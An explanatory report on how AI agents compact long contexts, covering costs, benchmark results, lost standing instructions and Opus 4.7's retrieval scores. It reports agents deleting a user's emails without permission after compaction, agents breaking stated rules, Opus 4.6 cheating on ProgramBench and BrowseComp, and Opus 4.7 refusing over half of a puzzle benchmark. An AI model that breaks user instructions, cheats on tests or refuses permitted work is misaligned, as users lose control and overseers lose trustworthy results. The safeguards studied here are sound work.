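Only 900,000 of those tokens are new. The rest is history that the model processes again.

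Now suppose the agent compacts at 150,000 tokens and each summary is 5,000 tokens. The request on turn 17 would contain 153,000 tokens, so Claude summarizes them and continues from the 5,000-token summary. The request on turn 18 contains 14,000 tokens. The context passes the threshold again on turns 34, 51, 68 and 85, and the session ends with 140,000 tokens in context. Total input is 8.4 million tokens, including 785,000 for the five compaction passes.

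For a long session with threshold C and summary length S, the total is roughly

n × (C + S)/2 + n × t × C/(C − S)

The first term is the number of turns multiplied by the average length of a request. The second is the number of tokens processed in the compaction passes, each of which reads about C tokens. Both terms grow linearly with the number of turns, whereas the total without compaction grows quadratically.

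The table gives the costs at Opus 4.6's standard prices. They include the summaries' output tokens but not the agent's ordinary output. The last column assumes that the five-minute cache never expires between requests and that the compaction pass can read from it. If Anthropic charged the full input price for that pass, each of the two compacted sessions would cost about $3 more.

| Session | Compactions | Longest input | Total input | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
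|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 0 | 900,000 | 45.45 million | $227.25 | $27.90 |
| Compaction at 150,000 | 5 | 158,000 | 8.41 million | $42.65 | $10.15 |
| Compaction at 50,000 | 16 | 59,000 | 3.66 million | $20.32 | $9.47 |

Without caching, compaction at the default threshold saves about $185. With caching, it saves about $18, because most of the history it removes would have been billed at a tenth of the normal price. Lowering the threshold from 150,000 to 50,000 tokens then saves only 68 cents more and adds 11 rounds of summarizing. For a developer who already uses caching, the choice of threshold depends mainly on how well the agent works.

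During the million-token beta, prompts over 200,000 tokens carried a surcharge, so the uncompacted session would have cost about $443 without caching. Neither compacted session would have had prompts long enough to incur the surcharge.

The difference is even smaller on newer models. On Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges a twentieth of the input price for cache reads. With the same token counts, the cached session would cost $13.41 without compaction and $6.62 with compaction at 150,000 tokens.

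Compaction can also interfere with caching because it replaces cached history with new text. The server has to cache the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of every request) again after each compaction, unless the developer marks the end of the prompt as a separate cache point. This matters most for agents with long instructions and many tools.

### Search results with compaction

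Anthropic's best evidence that Opus 4.6 can work through repeated compactions comes from BrowseComp, the set of hard-to-answer web questions that Xia and colleagues also used. Anthropic reports in the system card that Opus 4.6 scored 83.7% on the 1,266 questions. The model could search the web and run code, compacted its context at 50,000 tokens, and could use up to 10 million tokens in total. Anthropic set effort to max but turned thinking off because the model did better on this test without it.

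The score was originally 83.97%. In March, Anthropic ran an improved check for cheating, found three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways, and marked them wrong.

Anthropic varied the total token limit and told the model what it was. Opus 4.6 used fewer tokens than the limit allowed on most questions, but its accuracy rose substantially as the limit increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens, mainly because of gains on very hard questions. Opus 4.5 also improved with a higher limit, but Opus 4.6 scored about 20 points higher at the same average token use.

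Sonnet 4.5 did not get more answers right with a higher limit, even though compaction let it keep searching. Anthropic does not explain why. The model's summaries may have left out too much, or it may have stopped searching too early.

All these runs used compaction, so they don't show how much of the 83.7% was due to it. The 20-point lead over Opus 4.5 doesn't show this either, because both models had compaction. Xia and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect by running Qwen3.5 with and without compaction, and found that the model was more accurate with it.

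Opus 4.6 could read a million tokens, but for its main search results Anthropic compacted at 50,000, the lowest threshold it offers developers. It used the same threshold on DeepSearchQA, a set of 900 questions that require long lists of answers, and on the version of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, that allowed web search. Anthropic evidently did not think a search agent needed hundreds of thousands of tokens in context at once. It reports no BrowseComp scores for other thresholds, though, so 50,000 may not be the best value.

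Opus 4.6 did 2.8 points better on BrowseComp as a team of agents, scoring 86.6%. The lead agent had no search tools and could only assign work to subagents, each with a 200,000-token window. It compacted its context at 50,000 tokens and could use 1 million tokens in total. Most of the raw search results stay out of the lead agent's context, so it has less to summarize. But Anthropic doesn't report a limit on the subagents' combined token use, and the gain may just reflect more searching.

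### Compaction on demand

On 14 September 2026, Anthropic added a second form of compaction, also in beta, in which the developer's program requests the summary. The program sends the conversation with a request to compact it, and the API returns only a compaction block. In later requests, the program replaces the summarized messages with that block.

Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends the new form wherever it is available. One advantage is that the program chooses when to compact, so it can wait until the agent has fixed a bug and run the tests. A token threshold can trigger compaction while the agent is still tracing the bug, when details in the history matter most.

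With the threshold version, the user has to wait for Claude to finish the summary before the reply can begin. The new version can write the summary in the background, using a separate request, while the agent keeps working. When the summary arrives, the program puts it in place of the turns it covers and leaves the newer turns unchanged.

On-demand compaction also makes it easier to keep recent turns word for word, and can keep Claude's reasoning in them valid. Some newer models, such as Fable 5.2, accept earlier reasoning only if nothing before it has changed, so replacing the history with a developer's own summary invalidates the reasoning that follows. With threshold compaction, the developer has to remove the reasoning from any turns they put back, or let the API drop it.

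The new block carries a digital signature, according to *Compaction*, AWS's version of the guide. Developers can read the summary, but the API rejects the block if they have changed it. The server also screens custom instructions before summarizing. If the screening program flags them, the developer gets a refusal instead of a summary. If the program is unavailable, the developer gets an error and has to try again.

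For its own service, AWS lists Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as supporting the threshold version of compaction, and gives Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as examples of models that support the new version.

*Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025), a tutorial on Anthropic's website since updated for the new version, measures the effect of compaction on a small task. Sonnet 5.5 handled five invented customer-service tickets, first without compaction and then with a threshold of 5,000 tokens. The threshold can be this low because the developer's program decides when to compact.

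| Measure | No compaction | Two compactions |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 109,269 | 69,095 |
| Output tokens | 4,238 | 5,988 |
| All tokens | 113,507 | 75,083 |

Total token use fell by 34%, but the cost would fall by only 24%. Output rose because the model had to write the summaries, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token on Opus 4.6. The two runs had different tickets, so part of the difference between them may be chance.

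The first summary covered two finished tickets. For each, it recorded the customer, the problem, the priority and the team that would handle it. It also noted that the company's knowledge base had no category for shipping, so the model didn't have to rediscover this. It left out the full text of the replies and help articles, and the second summary no longer included the first customer's tracking number.

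Tickets suit compaction because they rarely depend on each other. Navid suggests thresholds of 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for separate items like these and 100,000 to 150,000 for tasks that need a lot of history. If the threshold is too low, the summary itself can trigger another compaction.

### Clearing old tool results

Context editing, which Anthropic introduced in September 2025, shortens the context by deleting parts of it. It mainly clears old tool results, such as the contents of files or web pages. By default, clearing starts once the input exceeds 100,000 tokens. The API removes the oldest results first, keeps the three most recent, and leaves a placeholder where each deleted result was.

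Suppose an agent has opened 50 files. After clearing, its context still contains the record of opening each file and its own comments, but the contents of only the last three files. It can reopen a file if it needs to. Compaction would instead summarize the whole conversation, including the user's messages and the agent's comments. Clearing is therefore safer when the exact wording of the conversation matters and most of the context is tool output. It also requires no extra pass through the model. But it can't shorten a conversation that consists mostly of messages, so compaction is more general.

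The API can clear old reasoning in a similar way. Developers can protect the results of particular tools from deletion, or combine clearing with Anthropic's memory tool, which lets Claude save notes in files. Claude then gets a warning when the context is close to the threshold and can save anything important before the API clears it.

Clearing a small amount of text can cost more than it saves, because everything after the first deletion has to be cached again. Suppose a cached prompt on Opus 4.6 has 100,000 tokens, with an old result near the beginning. Removing 5,000 tokens means caching up to 95,000 again, which costs 59 cents, while reading the original prompt from the cache would have cost 5 cents. Each later request is only a quarter of a cent cheaper, so the deletion pays for itself after about 218 requests, compared with 11 if 50,000 tokens are removed. Developers can therefore set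 a minimum amount to clear, and the API clears nothing if it can't remove that much.

Inspect, the model-testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute, offers these methods as separate options. Testers can use the developer's own compaction, have a model write an ordinary summary, or remove old reasoning and tool results. An agent's test score may depend on which method they choose.

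### OpenAI's unreadable summary

OpenAI also offers compaction on its servers. A developer can set a threshold, ask for compaction at a particular point in the conversation, or send the whole context to a separate service that returns a shorter one. Anthropic offers much the same choice between automatic and manual compaction.

The main difference is that OpenAI returns an encrypted item that, in its words, is "not intended to be human-interpretable". The item carries over what OpenAI calls key state and reasoning from the earlier conversation. OpenAI does not explain the encryption, but it usually hides its models' reasoning from customers, and encryption lets it pass that reasoning on without revealing it.

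This makes errors harder to find. If a Claude agent misses a deadline after compaction, the developer can check whether the summary includes the deadline and change the instructions if it doesn't. With OpenAI's version, the developer can only ask the model about the deadline or watch what it does next. Anyone checking whether an agent still has a safety instruction after compaction faces the same problem.

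## What does compaction lose, and does a larger window avoid the loss?

A summary of 5,000 tokens cannot hold everything in a history of 150,000. How much that matters depends on what the summary leaves out and whether the agent can find it again. A coding agent that forgets which functions it has written can reopen the files, but if it forgets that the user told it to leave the database alone, there may be no file that records the instruction.

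In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested Opus 4.6 and three other models for both kinds of loss. Opus 4.6 did its tasks about equally well however often it compacted, but its summaries often left out one of the rules in its original instructions.

### Task scores

The other models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four ran in the coding agent OpenCode, and the study used three benchmarks whose tasks take hours. In PaperBench, the agent must write code that reproduces the results of a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it gets a program that it can run but not read, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours on one GPU to train a small language model further. Salle and colleagues did not run Gemini on PostTrainBench.

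Salle and colleagues tried six compaction thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Opus 4.6 compacted an average of 4.9 times per run at the lowest threshold and 0.7 times at the highest, but its scores were similar at all six, as were GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. Gemini rarely compacted, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of compaction.

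The study used only three papers from PaperBench, two programs from ProgramBench and six combinations of model and test from PostTrainBench, with two runs of each. A score for Opus 4.6 at one threshold therefore rests on four to twelve runs, and compaction could lower a score by several points without anyone noticing. The scores also exclude runs that produced no valid submission. 380,000 tokens is only 38% of Opus 4.6's window, so the study does not show how the model performs when its window is nearly full.

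Salle and colleagues also compared five ways of compacting at the 160,000-token threshold. The table shows the PaperBench scores.

| Method | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model summarizes its own work | baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Same, and clear old tool results | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Same, and save the full history to a file | no clear change | no clear change | 0.24 |
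| Remove older reasoning before summarizing | no clear change | 0.43 | no clear change |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary | no clear change | 0.43 | 0.18 |

No method beat the plain summary on any of the benchmarks. Even saving the full history to a file, which in principle loses nothing, did not help Opus 4.6, probably because it could already recover most of what it needed from the code and notes it had written. Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks compaction-friendly because the goal never changes, no user gives new instructions midway, and the agent's work stays on disk.

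### The rules that disappear

ProgramBench also has three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The rules appear once, in the first message, so after a compaction the agent sees them only if the summary repeats them. Salle and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check every summary for each rule.

| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
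|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

The models dropped these rules despite an explicit instruction in the summary prompt to include constraints that should persist. Opus 4.6 did much better than the other two, but it ran at max effort and they ran at medium, which may explain some of the difference. One researcher labelled 110 summaries without seeing Sonnet 5's verdicts, and mostly agreed with them. Where they differed, Sonnet 5 had usually counted a missing rule as present, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

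Losses grew with repeated compaction. Across the models, the first summary in a run was missing an average of 0.92 rules, compared with 1.93 for the tenth and 2.65 for the thirtieth. Each summary builds on the one before, so a dropped rule has little chance of returning. Part of the increase is probably due to a change in the mix of models, because Opus 4.6 seldom compacted ten times in a run and the GPT models often did.

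Salle and colleagues studied instructions from real users in 44 Claude Code sessions, which used various underlying models and came from a public collection called SWE-chat. The sessions contained 269 instructions that still applied when compaction began, and the summaries kept 81% of them. The summaries dropped 6% of requests for features, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. With a second judge, from OpenAI, the measured overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, and the pattern was similar.

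Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. An agent building a feature needs to know what the feature is, but it can keep working without the instruction to ask before changing the database, so the summary may leave that instruction out.

This is a safety problem because people often control agents through instructions of this kind, such as "show me the draft before you send it". The user may state the rule only once, in conversation. If the summary omits it, no file contains it and no test fails. The agent carries on with the task, so the user has no reason to suspect anything is missing.

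Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much heavier losses. They wrote 15 standing instructions and inserted each into 150 histories of chat, tool use and online research, most of them about 100,000 tokens long. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived compaction. Most of the models that wrote the summaries were open. The one commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7% and 98% of the instructions, depending on the material and the prompt.

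Some of the difference between the two studies comes from the test material. Wang and colleagues built each chat history by joining about 128 separate conversations, and usually put the instruction in the first message. A summary of so many separate conversations could easily miss the instruction, although it did state that it applied for the rest of the session. But the joining can't explain the whole difference. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software bug reports, using unbroken records of agents fixing those bugs. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints.

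### From a missing rule to a broken one

An agent may behave well without the rule, or the situation the rule covers may never arise. Wang and colleagues tested one case where it did arise. A February 2026 incident prompted their test. An agent had deleted emails belonging to an AI alignment director at Meta, who had told it to confirm before acting.

In one experiment, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was asked to look through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of them. The summary had omitted it in the other 75, and the agent deleted emails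 in 28 of those (37%).

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a similar effect in seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each simulated session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and ended with a request that would break it. With the full history in context, no model broke the rule. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of sessions, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 19%.

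For 81 of these sessions, Chen also had several models judge whether the summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule 40% of the time when it was missing and never when it was present. In a separate experiment with the open model GLM-5.1, a summary without the rule led to violations 60% of the time, and adding the rule back to the same summary reduced this to zero. This is good evidence that the missing text caused the violations.

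Compaction increased violations of company-specific rules much more than violations of general safety norms. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for norms such as not deleting a production database, which models often follow without being told. Chen's sessions were short, though, and the summaries had a tight word limit. When Chen varied the limit, 88% of rules survived in summaries of up to 300 words and 23% in summaries of up to 15 words, though few real agents compact that severely.

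By contrast, Salle and colleagues found no clear link between rules missing from the summary and cheating. In ProgramBench runs with no violation before the first compaction, the agent broke a rule between one summary and the next in 0.6% of cases where the summary lacked that rule and 0.3% of cases where the summary kept it. Only 26 violations occurred in all, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In the SWE-chat sessions, agents violated 29% of the dropped instructions that became relevant again and 19% of the preserved ones, but this difference could also be due to chance.

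These results are compatible with the other two studies. Chen always followed compaction with a request for the forbidden action, whereas a ProgramBench agent can work for hours without any reason to go online. A missing rule does harm only when the agent has an occasion to break it. Such occasions may be rare in an average session, but one is enough to cause serious damage if the action is deleting an inbox.

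Opus 4.6 also broke rules that were still in its context. In 10 of its 12 ProgramBench runs with a violation, the first violation came before any compaction, typically within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps. Salle and colleagues write in their main text that cheating began before the first compaction, but their detailed counts support this only for Opus 4.6. For the two GPT models, it was true of just one run in 21. Most of the GPT models' violations followed a summary that lacked the rule, but their summaries nearly always lacked some rules, so the timing is weak evidence that the missing rule caused the violations.

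### What a summary adds

Summaries can also introduce errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) found that 21 of 29 agent systems prompt the model to include decisions or next steps in its summary. The model then has to work out a plan as well as record what happened, and the agent that reads the summary can't tell the plan from the record.

Min and Chen examined 667 summaries from OpenClaw, an agent system running GPT-5.6 Luna, on tasks involving everyday apps. Nearly all the names, numbers and other identifiers came from something the agent had seen, but 68% of the unfinished tasks on the summaries' to-do lists had no source in the tool outputs or the previous summary. Those tasks are not necessarily wrong, since a sensible plan has no source either. However, in 29 of the 35 failed runs they analysed, the mistake that caused the failure was an action that followed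 a specific entry in the summary.

In one example, a user asked the agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary described the task as sending the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend had not asked for.

Whether omissions or inaccuracies matter more depends on the task. Chen and colleagues, who built the compaction system Slipstream, attribute about 90% of compaction failures in their tests to omissions and the rest to false or altered content. They studied web searches and bug fixes, where losing one clue can stop progress. Min and Chen's tasks depend more on the exact scope of a request, which a paraphrase can easily distort.

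### Does a larger window avoid the loss?

An agent that never fills its window doesn't need to compact. In March 2026, Anthropic presented this as one of the main benefits of the million-token window and told developers that "lossy summarization" was no longer needed. It cited customer reports. One described an agent that used over 100,000 tokens searching logs and source code, then lost details to compaction and repeated work without making progress. The makers of Devin Review, a code review agent, said they no longer had to split large changes into pieces and that reviews had improved.

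Only one of these customers gave a figure for compaction, a 15% decrease. That is surprisingly small, because an agent that compacts whenever its window is full should compact about 80% less often with a window five times as large. The customer may have kept a lower compaction threshold, or the count may include users who still had the smaller window. Another customer raised its limit from 200,000 tokens to 500,000, rather than the full million, and found that its agent used fewer tokens overall. Anthropic chose these testimonials for an announcement, and they include no details of how anyone measured the results.

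In Salle and colleagues' data, raising the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens cut Opus 4.6's compactions by 86%. With a threshold of a million tokens, most of those runs would presumably have finished without compacting. The three ProgramBench rules would then have stayed in context to the end, though this would not have prevented the ten cases in which Opus 4.6 broke a rule before its first compaction.

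Keeping the full history can also improve results, at least when the history is short. Min and Chen ran two models on two benchmarks with and without compaction, and the full history gave higher accuracy in three of the four combinations, by 3 to 11 percentage points. In the fourth, compaction was 2 points better. With compaction, GPT-5.6 Luna also took 18.6 steps per app task instead of 12.1 and used 16% more tokens in total. This fits the report from the customer whose agent used fewer tokens with a larger window. But the uncompacted histories in these tests averaged only about 7,000 to 14,000 tokens, far too short for much context rot. In the much longer searches that Xia and colleagues studied, Qwen3.5 did better with compaction.

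When work outgrows even a million-token window, the summary has to cover more than it would with a smaller window. On one set of tool-use histories, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept as many as 90% of instructions when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but the share fell as the history grew. At 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% with the better of two prompts. The summaries stayed about the same length while the histories became ten times longer, which left less room for each instruction.

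Early compaction, however, means more rounds, and each round is another chance to lose a rule. Wang and colleagues measured single compactions, not whole sessions, so their results don't show which threshold would preserve the most instructions over a day's work. Nobody has published such a test for Opus 4.6 with histories close to a million tokens.

### Fading without compaction

Even if the history stays intact, an instruction near the beginning may lose its influence. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports that this happens mainly to prohibitions, which agents increasingly broke as the conversation went on, while they kept following instructions to do something.

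If a model is told to end each reply with a certain phrase, every reply gives it a new example to imitate, whereas a ban on bullet points leaves no visible example and the model has to override its default each time. Gamage considers this explanation but puts more weight on competition for attention, because by turn 25 a rule from turn 2 competes with 23 turns of other text. The argument for this is indirect, since it rests on some models following even the positive instructions unreliably at first. Imitation alone would not predict that, but the finding doesn't establish that attention is the cause.

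*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which the user told a model to begin every reply with the letter r. The model did so in the first turn, but not in the fourth or the tenth. A modified system that put the instruction into every prompt also failed in the fourth turn, but complied again in the tenth. This is only one conversation, but it shows that a model can fail to follow an instruction even when it is in the prompt.

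*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) draws the same distinction between remembering a constraint and obeying it, and tests whether ordinary social pressure in a long dialogue leads a model to give way. Retrieval tests such as MRCR can't measure whether a model obeys a constraint, because a standing rule has to influence the agent's behaviour even when nobody mentions it. Opus 4.6's score of 78.3% in the 1M bin therefore doesn't show how well it would follow a prohibition from 800,000 tokens earlier.

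In its current documentation, Anthropic is more cautious than in its March announcement and recommends keeping the active context small "because response quality degrades as a conversation grows". Claude Code still compacts sessions that have a million-token window, and users can set an earlier threshold (Anthropic's example is 500,000 tokens). The larger window helps avoid unnecessary summaries, but users still need to protect important instructions.

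### Keeping instructions in force

The simplest protection is to put a rule somewhere that compaction doesn't change. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the software kept unchanged. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the same rule was a user's instruction and by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory.

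Claude Code users can write standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic, what happens to an instruction after compaction depends on where the user put it.

| Place of the instruction | After compaction |
|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder | Claude Code reads it again from disk |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder | It returns when Claude next works with a file there |
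| A rule for certain files only | It returns when Claude next works with a matching file |
| The conversation | It survives only if the summary includes it |

This prevents the loss of rules that the user knows in advance, but many instructions come up in the middle of a session, and the user has to remember to save those or ask Claude to do it. Anthropic also advises keeping each file under 200 lines because Claude follows longer ones less reliably.

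Software can collect instructions automatically instead. Wang and colleagues had a small open model read each user message, copy any standing instruction to a separate list, and attach the list to every summary. This preserved 90% to 95% of the instructions. In a test with two possible answers per question, the share of answers that followed the instructions rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%. Checking a history of 100,000 tokens took at most 13 seconds. Asking for the instructions in the summary prompt worked less well, preserving fewer than 40% of them in the chat histories.

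Chen's version of this method, called constraint pinning, added about 47 tokens after each compaction and eliminated violations in the main test for all seven models. The agents also completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary history, so pinning did not make them overcautious. The method works only for rules that the software can identify and quote, and it needs a way to remove instructions that the user later withdraws.

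Repeating a rule doesn't always undo the effects of a bad summary. When the user in the inbox experiment restated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary omitted the instruction and changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. If the user restated the rule after such a summary, the agent would have conflicting instructions.

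Keeping recent turns word for word, which Anthropic's API allows, protects the latest requests and test results from paraphrase, but it doesn't protect a rule from the start of the session. A method that kept only the last five turns preserved none or almost none of the instructions that Wang and colleagues had placed in the first message. In Chen's tests, a method that kept the oldest turn as well as the newest ones led to no violations. It would be better for an agent's software to keep both the oldest and newest turns, though a rule from the middle would still be at risk.

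Another approach is to check the summary before the agent relies on it. In Slipstream, the agent continues working from the full history while another process writes the summary. A judge then compares the summary with the agent's next few steps and has it repaired if it lacks a fact or plan that those steps depended on. Chen and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points in all 12 combinations of model, task and threshold they tried. Writing the summary in the background without the check saved time but did not improve accuracy.

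The Slipstream experiments used two small open models and thresholds of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, so Opus 4.6 might gain less. Slipstream's check is also less suited to preserving standing rules than the thread of the current task. It watches an average of two steps in web searches and four in coding, and a rule about deleting files may not come up in that time.

Min and Chen's method deletes summary entries that have no source in the tool outputs or the previous summary. It raised the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. But in their tests, the user made only one request, which always stayed in the context window. In an ordinary conversation, the software would also have to count the user's earlier messages as a source, or it might delete the instructions that other methods try to save.

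All these methods only keep the text of a rule in the model's context, and Opus 4.6 sometimes broke rules that were still there. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md files as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends a hook for anything that Claude must never do. A hook is a small program that Claude Code runs at a fixed point, such as before every tool use, and it can block an action regardless of what the model has decided. A hook that blocks email deletions the user hasn't approved works equally well after any number of compactions.

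## Why did Opus 4.7 score far lower, and where do models stand now?

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, ten weeks after Opus 4.6. In the company's tests, it was better at programming, reading images and most professional tasks, but much worse at MRCR v2. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) reports that the score fell from 91.9% for Opus 4.6 to 59.2% for Opus 4.7 in the 256K bin, and from 78.3% to 32.2% in the 1M bin. In the 1M bin, Opus 4.7 lost about three quarters of the gain over Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had advertised in February.

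Opus 4.7 also fell behind GPT-5.4, which scored 79.3% and 36.6%. It roughly tied with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in the 256K bin, where Gemini scored 59.1%, and beat it by about six points in the 1M bin.

These figures compare Opus 4.7 at max effort with Opus 4.6 at 64K thinking. Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6 at max effort, which is a fairer comparison. Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% and 76.0% at that setting, so the drops are 34 and 44 points. Each bin has only about 100 problems, but differences this large are not due to chance.

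### GraphWalks scores rose

On the GraphWalks 1M set, Opus 4.7 scored 58.6% on BFS problems and 75.1% on parents problems, up from 38.7% and 72.0% for Opus 4.6 at max effort. Anthropic had altered this test before, but both models took the same version, with the same mix of lengths and the same changes to the scoring and the BFS prompt. The system card for Opus 4.8, the next model, lists the two lengths separately for all three models, and the halves average out to the scores Anthropic had published earlier.

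Most of the improvement was on the longest inputs. At 1,024K tokens, the BFS score rose from 16.3% to 40.3% and the parents score from 48.6% to 56.6%. At 256K, the BFS score rose by 16 points, but the parents score fell slightly, from 95.4% to 93.6%.

Opus 4.7 got better at following links through a million tokens but worse at picking one of eight similar replies out of a much shorter conversation. It therefore did not get worse at long inputs in general, and any explanation of the MRCR drop has to account for both results.

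### Did Opus 4.7 think too little?

A few days after the release, AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz offered an explanation in *Opus 4.7 Part 2* (2026). As he understood it, Opus 4.6 had reached its MRCR score with a very large thinking budget, which Opus 4.7 does not support. He is right that Opus 4.7 lacks this option, as it offers only adaptive thinking.

But Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% and 76.0% without a fixed budget, using adaptive thinking at max effort. Opus 4.7 scored 59.2% and 32.2% in the same mode, so removing the fixed-budget option cannot by itself explain the drop.

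A weaker version of the explanation is still possible. Under adaptive thinking, Opus 4.7 may treat a request to copy out an old reply as easy and barely reason about it, where Opus 4.6 would have counted through the candidates. Mowshowitz suspects that something like this causes most of the model's weak spots, and quotes an example from the journalist Kelsey Piper. Opus 4.7 identified Piper as the author of 1,000 words of unpublished fiction in five out of five attempts through the API with maximum thinking. In the chat app it was unreliable, and sometimes got the answer only when Piper pushed it to think more.

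That example shows that too little thinking can hurt Opus 4.7, but the problem went away at maximum effort, the setting Anthropic used for MRCR. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 used about 5,000 tokens per question at low effort and 55,000 at max. Anthropic has not published the number of thinking tokens the model used on MRCR, which would largely settle whether too little thinking lowered its score there.

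Outsiders could test this. The 256K problems fit in the public context window, and users can still prompt Opus 4.7 to think carefully and step by step. Running the 256K problems once would cost roughly $130 in input tokens. If the extra instruction brought the score back to around 90%, the weak version of the explanation would be right.

Opus 4.7 scored 79.3% on BrowseComp, the web search test, against 83.7% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had turned thinking off for both models because each did better without it, so too little thinking does not explain the gap. However, the test conditions were not identical, because Opus 4.6 compacted its context at 50,000 tokens and Opus 4.7 at 200,000.

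Opus 4.7 also appeared to be worse on DeepSearchQA, with an F1 score of 89.1% against 91.3% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had again set the compaction threshold at 50,000 tokens for Opus 4.6 and 200,000 for Opus 4.7. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic reran the test with no compaction and a limit of 1 million tokens instead of 10 million. Opus 4.7 then scored 89.4% and Opus 4.6 scored 88.7%, a difference well within the margin of error, so the earlier gap probably came from the settings. Compaction settings don't explain the decline on MRCR, because that test doesn't use compaction.

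### The new tokenizer

According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Opus 4.7's new tokenizer can produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same text. An MRCR prompt near the 256K bin's upper limit, which is 262,144 tokens by OpenAI's count, could therefore be about 350,000 tokens long for Opus 4.7.

The longer inputs produced by the new tokenizer are very unlikely to explain the 34-point drop. They are at most a third longer, and Opus 4.6 lost only 14 to 17 points between the 256K bin and the 1M bin, where the prompts are four times as long. GraphWalks prompts also went through the new tokenizer, and those scores mostly rose.

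In the 1M bin, the extra tokens push more problems past the million-token limit. Truncating those prompts could have removed the reply the model needed to find, but Anthropic probably didn't do this, since it ran GraphWalks problems that exceed the limit. Truncation also can't explain the one-third drop in the 256K bin's score, because every prompt there fits easily.

### Refusals and lack of interest

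The researcher davidad, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said Opus 4.7 knows more science and writes better code but is "less engaged by pointless brainteasers and needle-in-haystack searches". Some independent tests fit this description. Lech Mazur, who runs several language model benchmarks, found that Opus 4.7 refused more than half of the word puzzles in one of them. On the puzzles it answered, it scored 90.9%, against 94.7% for Opus 4.6. It also scored lower on a test of recognising themes, 72.8 against 80.6, and refusals did not affect that result.

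The GraphWalks results are a problem for this account. Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6 at tracing arrows between random strings of digits, a task at least as pointless as finding the sixth riddle about cars. For the account to be right, the model would have to be bored by one artificial test and not the other.

If outright refusals explained the whole drop, Opus 4.7 would have refused 36% of the problems in the 256K bin and 58% in the 1M bin. This assumes that it scored zero when it refused and was as accurate as Opus 4.6 when it answered. Refusals on that scale would be hard for Anthropic to overlook, and there is no obvious reason for them to increase with length.

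MRCR also gives a zero to any reply that doesn't start with the required random string, so a formatting habit could lower the score a lot. Such a habit seems unlikely in a model that Anthropic describes as following instructions more literally than its predecessors. But readers can't tell from the average score how often the model refused, left out the string, copied the reply badly or perfectly copied the wrong poem. Anthropic's published results do not include a breakdown of the errors, which would rule out several explanations.

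### A trade for coding ability or lower costs

Opus 4.7's programming scores rose while its retrieval scores fell. It scored 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, up from 80.8%, and 64.3% on the harder SWE-bench Pro, up from 53.4%. Many users assumed that Anthropic had given up retrieval to get better programming, but the scores changing at the same time is not evidence that one change caused the other. The ATLAS study found almost no relationship between models' ranks on MRCR and on long-context code, so there is no general sign that developers have to choose between them.

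A narrower, more plausible explanation is that Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.6 on tasks like MRCR and Opus 4.7 on fewer of them, because it had stopped treating the test as a goal. This would explain why the decline was so specific, and it fits what Anthropic has since said about MRCR. It is still a guess, because Anthropic has not described the long-context training of either model.

Other users suspected that Anthropic wanted to cut costs and might have adopted a form of attention that uses less computing power but misses more detail. Mowshowitz also thinks rapid growth has forced the company to economize on computing power.

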